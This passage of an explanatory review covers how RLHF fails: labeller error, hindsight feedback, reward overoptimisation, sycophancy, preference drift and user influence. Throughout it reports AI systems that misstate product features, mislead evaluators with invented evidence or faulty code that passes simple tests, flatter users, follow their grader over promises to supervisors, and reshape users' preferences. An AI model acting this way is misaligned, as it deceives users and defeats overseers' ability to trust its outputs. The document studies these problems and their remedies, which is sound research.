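apparent utility = true utility + overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks best to the labeller has higher apparent utility than the truly best policy but lower true utility. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that each outcome always looks the same to the labeller. It applies to DPO as well as RLHF.

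One possible remedy is to model what the labeller believes. A learner given the labeller's beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But developers rarely know what labellers believe about events they can't see. Even if they did, the labellers' choices may not determine the reward, because labellers can't express a preference between outcomes that look identical to them. Where possible, showing labellers more is a more direct solution.

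### Judging after the consequences

Labellers often have to predict how well an answer will work. Someone choosing between two answers about removing wine stains, for example, usually hasn't tried either method. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such predictions are a poor basis for training because the system can influence them. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by making a television sound better than it is.

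Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows evaluators a simulated consequence before they judge. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features and prices, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model than the chatbot, played the customer, decided whether to buy and then compared two chatbots' service. For ordinary RLHF it made this comparison straight after the conversation, while for RLHS it was first told whether the product met the customer's requirement, such as 8K resolution. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

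They also calculated a true utility for each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. During training with immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

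The researchers then tested finished chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

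The two chatbots were almost indistinguishable when developers would normally ask for feedback. This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that harms them, but weaker evidence about training on human labels, because a language model supplied all the training judgments. The shopping task also has an unusually clear and immediate outcome, whereas career advice may take years to prove right or wrong.

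Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help if it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then can't improve its score by making false promises. Hindsight therefore removes the incentive to mislead, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a stain remover will work, the chatbot would still be rewarded for recommending it.

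### When the system outperforms its judge

These problems get worse as systems are given harder tasks. A person can check a short answer about laundry, but a long program may contain errors that take an expert hours to find. Training also removes the mistakes that labellers notice, but leaves or even rewards the ones they miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reliably people judge model outputs on tasks with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On the reading questions, with a reward model trained for that task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

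Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. But in the programming task, the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. The experiment shows that standard RLHF can make errors harder to catch, but not how often this happens in today's larger systems.

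### Can AI help people judge?

One proposal is to have an AI system point out flaws that people would miss. CriticGPT, a model trained to do this, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also report that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, has helped only when the judge lacks information that the debaters have.

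People may defer to the AI when they shouldn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. A language model alone got 75% right. People got 55% right unaided and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. Showing them arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong but didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

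Dividing fact-checking between people and an AI has improved accuracy. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

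The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them search results and quotations from web pages worked best. This improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and didn't measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they made more mistakes by following the AI. With quotations alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. The reference answers came from more careful human raters, which suggests that skill and time still matter.

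Splitting a judgment into separate criteria is less clearly helpful. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues also scored answers against detailed checklists written by legal experts. The better answer scored higher only 54% of the time, whereas the lawyers chose it 67% of the time in direct comparisons. Checklist scoring also took more than twice as long. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, both answers got the same score. Part of the advantage of direct comparisons may come from the lawyers' preference for longer answers, and a different checklist might do better, though any checklist covers only the qualities its writers thought to include.

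How much an aid helps also depends on who uses it. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with a more practised group, unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

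## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard?

A reward model learns labellers' mistakes along with their good judgments, and it makes further mistakes on outputs unlike those in its training data. Even if these errors are rare, optimising a model against the learned reward makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that score highly only because of an error. The learned reward can then keep rising while the outputs stop getting closer to what people want, or move further from it. Researchers call this overoptimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

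### How a rare output takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Each has a true acceptability, the probability that it is good enough for the person who asked. The learned reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score for some feature, such as a confident tone, that the preference data favoured but that doesn't make an output better.

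| Output | Probability before training | True acceptability | Spurious score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model would do well in an ordinary test. Across the reference policy's outputs, its scores correlate at 0.88 with true acceptability. In pairs of different outputs drawn from the reference policy, it would rank the better one higher 92% of the time. It is wrong only about the third output, which the reference policy rarely produces.

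The formula for the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The table shows what happens as 1/λ increases.

| 1/λ | Probability of the third output | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
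| 10 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.9 |

Weak optimisation mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, because the first has a learned reward 0.14 higher. The third output's learned reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, so this difference has little effect until optimisation is much stronger. Once 1/λ passes about 120, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer monitoring only that reward would not notice the decline.

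Gans also proves that if the learned reward equalled true acceptability, training could not lower average acceptability at any λ, so strong optimisation can lower it only when the reward contains errors.

The KL penalty is the standard defence, and in this example it works well if λ is about 1/30. But to find that value, the developer would need to know how acceptable the policy's outputs really are, which means asking people again. The penalty also depends only on how far probabilities have moved, not on whether the change was an improvement. If an excellent output started at 2%, the penalty would discourage raising its probability just as much as it does for the bad one.

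### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, both to supply preference labels and to measure true reward. They trained other reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against them, and tracked true reward as the policy moved away from the reference policy. True reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies, then declined. The experiment therefore shows how a learned reward model diverges from the model it was trained to imitate, but it leaves out the mistakes that people make.

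The 2023 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of true reward, satisfies

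improvement ≤ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit comes from the KL divergence. Best-of-N sampling, a simple way to optimise, draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N from the reference policy. If rewards are normally distributed and N is large, the highest reward is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the improvement grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

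The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In this model, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises the limit by 37%, and doubling the data from there would raise it by less than 3%.

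Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM). A policy that moves less than this misses some of the possible improvement, while one that moves more risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, 500 times as many comparisons would justify about 6.2 more units of KL divergence, whatever the value of p.

However, the bound is a ceiling on true reward and doesn't by itself predict a decline. The proof that a policy can come close to the ceiling uses an ideal learned reward, equal to each response's expected true reward given the data. Optimising this reward harder never lowers true reward on average. True reward falls only if the reward model overrates the responses it scores highest, as in the three-output example.

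To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data. They then used each smaller model for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached.

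For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The tests couldn't separate √(log M) from log M for this model, but they favoured √(log M) for the larger ones. The results were similar when the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels.

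This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns, at least when they all come from the reference policy's answers. It is weaker evidence for the recommended KL divergence, because the researchers fitted the height of each peak, not the KL divergence where it occurred. They also only selected or reweighted existing answers, and have not tested the rule on a policy trained by reinforcement learning or on labels from people.

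### Penalising uncertain rewards

Another defence is to lower the reward of outputs that the reward model is unsure about. An ordinary reward model gives a single number with no margin of error, so developers can train several reward models and look at where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for combining their scores:

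cautious reward = −λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ))

The average is over the reward models' scores r for the same output. When λ is large, the cautious reward is close to the ordinary average. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest of those scores. Hahami and colleagues use the same λ in the KL penalty for simplicity, so the reward becomes more cautious as the penalty weakens and optimisation gets stronger. A developer could set the two separately.

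Suppose ten reward models agree on the first two outputs in the earlier example, but eight give the third output 0.75 and two give it 0.20. Its average reward is still 0.64. With λ = 0.1, its cautious reward is 0.36, which is lower than the reward of either other output. With λ = 0.005, its cautious reward is 0.21. The ordinary reward led to the third output 69% of the time with λ = 0.005, but the cautious reward almost always leads to the first.

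If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to

cautious reward = mean − variance / (2λ)

This version is easier to estimate from a few reward models, but it can be far too cautious when λ is small. For the third output at λ = 0.005, it gives about −4.2, even though no reward model scored the output below 0.20.

Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that cautious ways of combining reward models reduced overoptimisation. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the models can share the same failures, and that using the models' lowest score can do worse than averaging when the models are too few or too similar.

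The main weakness of this approach is that the reward models can share the same errors. If all ten had learned from labellers who liked a confident tone, all ten might give the third output 0.64. The variance would then be zero, so the formula would change nothing. Disagreement between reward models shows where they had too little data, but not whether all the data was biased in the same way. The method also penalises good outputs that are unusual.

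### Labelling what the policy now produces

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. In the three-output example, only 2% of pairs drawn from the policy before training would compare the first output with the third. After training with 1/λ = 200, 43% would. Labellers would then see this pair many times, and if they judged it correctly, the reward model would learn to score the third output below the first. Another round of training would then correct the policy.

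This worked in the Atari experiments described earlier, where lasting failures appeared only when researchers froze the reward model. An Atari agent that stops scoring is easy to spot, but language models can fail in ways that labellers miss, as when RLHF led evaluators to accept more wrong answers to reading questions. Fresh labels correct a reward model that mispredicts the labellers' preferences, but they only confirm the error if the labellers themselves prefer the third output. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that repeated rounds can leave the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots.

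The scaling results don't settle how much fresh labels help. Aouad and colleagues chose all their pairs in advance and left for future work the case where new pairs depend on earlier results.

### How training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, is one error that can start with labellers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes it worse. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic answer agrees, while a correct one says that muscle can't turn into fat.

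Let g(y) be any measurable feature of an answer y. Here g is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy under the usual objective changes the average of g by

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the same answers. The proof is short. Under the trained policy, the average of g is the reference policy's average of g · exp(r/λ), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreement goes together with a high value of exp(r/λ).

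When g can only be 0 or 1, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user, m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers have a reward of 1, and correcting answers have a reward of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, training raises agreement to 54%.

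A reference policy that is already confident of the right answer offers limited protection against strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears with such a policy, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero, but this holds only for moderate optimisation. If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, training with λ = 0.5 raises the rate to just 2.7%, but training with λ = 0.1 raises it to 60%.

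Under weak optimisation, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 2. Training increases agreement at λ = 1 but reduces it at λ = 0.25, because the few high-reward corrections then dominate. In other cases, weak optimisation reduces agreement and strong optimisation increases it, so a small amount of training may not show what more training will do.

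### From labellers' choices to the learned reward

A reward model favours agreement only if something in its data does. Shapira and colleagues show that the relevant comparisons are those between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They measure labeller bias as

bias = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices accurately and there is enough data, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, for example, it ends up with a reward 0.41 higher.

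The average is over log-odds, so it can favour the answers that win fewer comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the agreement is absurd. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons but have a slightly lower average reward than correcting answers, so a developer who only counts wins could get the direction of the bias wrong.

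Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would reduce the learned reward's bias towards sycophancy, but nobody has tested this in their framework.

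One study tested how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user over accuracy. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

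The researchers next used best-of-N sampling with answers from a different language model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This fits the theory well, and it means that optimisation should reduce sycophancy on most of these prompts. The overall effect therefore depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and on how often the reference policy agrees. In a separate comparison, a published model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

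The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because the instructions to support the user could also have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the study didn't control for length or sentiment. Companies often use larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty c from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

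c = max{0, λ · log(m₁/m₀)}

In the muscle example, c is 0.5, which equals the reward gap between the two kinds of answer, so agreement stays at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy. The rest of what the reward model has learned, including which corrections are clearest, still affects the policy.

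The penalty prevents an increase but leaves the original 30% in place. It also requires a program that can tell whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Recognising agreement is difficult when an answer only hints at it, and strong optimisation could exploit the program's mistakes. Knowing whether the user is wrong is even harder outside factual tests, and a developer who knew this could often reward accuracy directly. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

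### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

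The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores answers that correct the user 0.5 higher than answers that agree, while user ratings score answers that agree 1 higher. If the total reward is 80% primary signal and 20% ratings, answers that correct the user score 0.2 higher overall. If it is 60% primary signal and 40% ratings, answers that agree score 0.1 higher, and by the covariance formula training increases agreement.

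The episode is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said that several changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, may have combined to cause the problem. It didn't publish a test of each change separately. However, thumbs-up ratings come from the same people who write the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation.

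OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its standard tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to get them by being agreeable would also pass. The ratings were also fresh labels on the product's own answers, and collecting such labels is a remedy that works when people can recognise the mistake.

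In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Models that follow the grader

A policy can also learn to do whatever it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way, so developers can't distinguish them by their scores.

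The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and act accordingly.

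They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
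|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, more often than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. This suggests later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

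These results don't show that preference training has the same effect, because the grader came from a training run aimed at capabilities and was not a reward model trained on people's choices. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that released models receive. But the definition of reward-seeking covers reward models too, and if preference training did produce reward-seeking, the remedies above would be of limited use. A policy that correctly predicts the reward model's scores can earn high ones without moving far from the reference policy or choosing outputs with uncertain rewards. Fresh labels would help only if they included cases where the reward model and the labellers disagree.

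## What if people's preferences change?

New labels can correct a reward model, but they sometimes contradict the old ones even when the same person gives both. Suppose someone preferred the short answer about wine stains in March and prefers the long one in June. They may have misread an answer one time. They may have changed their mind, perhaps because they ruined a shirt by following the short answer, which left out a step. Or they may have come to expect long answers after three months of using a chatbot that writes them.

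The recorded choices look the same in every case, but the right response depends on why the answer changed. If the person made a mistake, the developer should average the answers. If they reconsidered, the newer answer is probably the better guide. If the chatbot changed what they like, training on the newer answer may reward the chatbot for influencing them. A lasting change in one person's preferences is called preference drift, whether the person or the chatbot caused it.

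### What repeated questions reveal

The simplest way to separate noise from drift is to ask the same question again. Suppose a person's preferences are stable, and each answer has an independent probability e of being wrong. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

If 12% of repeated answers disagree, each answer is wrong about 6.4% of the time. These errors don't depend on the date, so the disagreement rate should be the same whether a question is repeated after ten days or ten weeks.

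Under drift, the rate grows with the gap. Let d be the disagreement that noise alone produces, and q the share of questions on which the person's preference has reversed since the first session. Then

disagreement = d + q(1 − 2d)

Suppose people's answers differ on 12% of questions repeated within a session (d). If their preferences have reversed on 5% of questions after one month (q), disagreement with their original answers rises to 15.8%. If q reaches 10% after two months, disagreement rises to 19.6%. A developer can estimate d by repeating questions within a session, then use the later sessions to solve for q.

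In practice, people may remember their earlier answer, which makes d look too small. A bad mood can also affect a whole session and make answers from different days disagree more, even if preferences haven't changed. But moods add the same amount of disagreement at every gap between sessions, while drift adds more as the gap grows, so it helps to test several gaps. It is hard to tell the two apart from a single gap. For example, in the study mentioned earlier, people preferred the same response three days later in only 68% of comparisons, but an error rate of 20% would produce the same result without any drift.

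Even a clear increase shows only that preferences changed. To find out whether the person has good reasons for the change, researchers have to ask them. They also have to compare the person with similar people who didn't use the system to find out whether it caused the change.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated questions about a difficult moral choice. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, 132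 of whom completed all five.

Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that participants wouldn't recognise them. For each person and pair, the researchers measured how often an answer departed from that person's usual choice. This rate averaged about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. If these departures were independent errors, two answers to the same question would disagree 11% to 32% of the time.

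Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the features were more evenly balanced. People also changed their answers more if they weighed many features or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue that the instability is more than random noise. The link between difficulty and instability supports this only weakly, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern from noise alone.

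A better test of drift compares whole sessions. The researchers fitted a simple decision rule to each person's 60 answers in a session, then checked how often the rules from two sessions made the same choice on 10,000 random pairs. They corrected for chance:

agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)

If two rules match on 80% of pairs, and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased, as we would expect if preferences drift, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the time gap explains very little of the variation between people and sessions.

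The researchers also tested how instability affects a model's predictions. They split participants at the median on both measures, which gave 147 people with relatively stable answers and rules, and 153 with unstable ones. When they trained a separate Bradley–Terry network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though this model made more errors in every group.

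For unstable participants, a network trained on answers from session 1, 3 or 4 also made more errors the later the session it predicted. The trend was similar for session 2 but not statistically clear (p = 0.06). Other participants showed a smaller trend.

The groups differ partly because of how the researchers formed them, since someone who answers the same question differently each time is bound to be harder to predict. The rise in errors over time is stronger evidence of drift, but the researchers had selected this group partly because its members' decision rules changed. The result therefore shows that drift can hurt predictions, but it doesn't show how common drift is.

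The reasons for the changes are also unclear. People with stable answers came to rely more heavily on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they care about. A developer should trust their earlier answers if they were tired and their later ones if they had worked out what they care about. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. They add that the study lasted only days and that its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

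### When people think again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and reasons from everyday chatbot use. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate a conversation when it happened, and again when an email on a related subject suggested that they might have acted on it. Of the 182 conversations it recorded, 71 received both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average.

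Trust ratings changed in 40 of these conversations and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Another said in an interview that a recipe had looked useful until they tried to cook it.

These are good reasons to revise a rating, but the numbers are weak evidence of a general pattern. The average fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five qualities. Five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

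The preferences of the person who learned about the policy also stayed the same. They wanted accurate information throughout and found out they hadn't received it. In a case like this, the later rating is a better measurement of the same utility, as with the hindsight ratings of shopping advice described earlier. It is harder to decide what to do when a person's priorities change even though they have the same facts.

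### Giving recent labels more weight

If preferences really have drifted, a developer can make old labels count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add this to DPO by multiplying the loss for each comparison by a weight:

weight = η^age

Here age is the number of time steps since the label was given, with 0 for the newest, and η is a number below 1. With η = 0.95, a label from 10 steps ago has a weight of 60%, and one from 50 steps ago has 8%.

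Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps of equal size. Labellers choose the short answer 70% of the time in the first 80 steps and 30% of the time in the last 20. Ordinary training weights all labels equally, so support for the short answer averages 62% and the model learns the old preference. If each step instead gets η = 0.95 times the weight of the next, the last 20 steps receive about 65% of the total weight. Support for the short answer falls to 44%, so the model learns to favour the long answer, but it still underestimates how strongly labellers now prefer it.

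This weighting makes less use of labels the developer has already paid for. If preferences haven't changed, 100 steps weighted this way give an estimate only about as precise as 39 equally weighted steps would. A lower η adapts faster but wastes more data, and Son and colleagues found that it also slows training. A simpler method keeps only the most recent labels. In a small simulation, it eventually reached similar accuracy but took longer to train.

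Choosing η well requires knowing how much people have changed. In the simplified case that Son and colleagues analyse, where d numerical features describe each answer, they set

η = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

where B is an upper limit on the total drift over T time steps. With 8 features, 100 steps and a B of 2, this gives 0.95. Their guarantee on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data if B stays the same. With fixed preferences, standard guarantees need only four times as much, though a version of DPO designed for noisy labels has the same slow rate.

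The researchers tested the method on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using three kinds of simulated drift.

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions shift gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Over 60% of preferences predicted correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| Labels switch suddenly from one reward model's judgments to another's | Up to about 20 points better than ordinary methods when the switch came late and affected most pairs |
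| Labels shift gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points better than ordinary DPO |

The weighted method also matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change, so the loss of data did no visible harm in that test. Adding the time step to each prompt instead, so that the model could learn the trend, made little difference.

The simulations suit the method because their old labels are out of date. Real preferences are likely to drift unevenly. People may change their minds about how a chatbot should discuss a war while still wanting short instructions for washing a shirt, but a single η discounts both kinds of label equally. If the disagreement in the data is noise, discounting only throws information away. Recent labels may also come from different people, in which case the method tracks who was asked rather than a change in what people want.

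### The limits of asking again

Developers can also retrain on new feedback, but they have to pay for the labels and risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. *LifeAlign* (2025) proposes limiting this by fine-tuning selectively on new preferences while protecting behaviour learned from the old ones.

Fresh feedback can also reflect a temporary influence rather than a preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a short content moderation campaign for the public good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and adjusted their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The users may have acquired new tastes, or the campaign may have revealed tastes they already had, but the recommender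 made the same adjustment in either case.

### When the system can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of how a system can gain from changing people. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout. Their model has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This includes everything that affects their judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can change both the situation s and the person:

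probability of reaching (s′, θ′) = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob doesn't want this, and the first exposure has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each exposure at 100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob judges each step as it happens, the total over H steps is

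−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system can learn to do this without being designed to manipulate him. Training favors actions that lead to a high total, and a system can raise it either by serving Bob's preferences better or by giving him preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The result depends on which of Bob's preferences we use to judge it. Over three steps, the exposures are worth −300 by his original preferences, 100 if he judges each one at the time, and 300 by his final preferences. If only his final preferences count, influencing him is worthwhile even over a single step. Retraining on new labels wouldn't help, because Bob would now ask for more conspiracy theories.

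Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to counting a person's final judgment, because labellers compare answers after reading them, when any flattery or persuasion has already affected them. This is one way to understand sycophancy. A single answer about laundry is unlikely to change what the reader wants, but the concern is greater for systems that interact with the same person for months and learn from that person's reactions.

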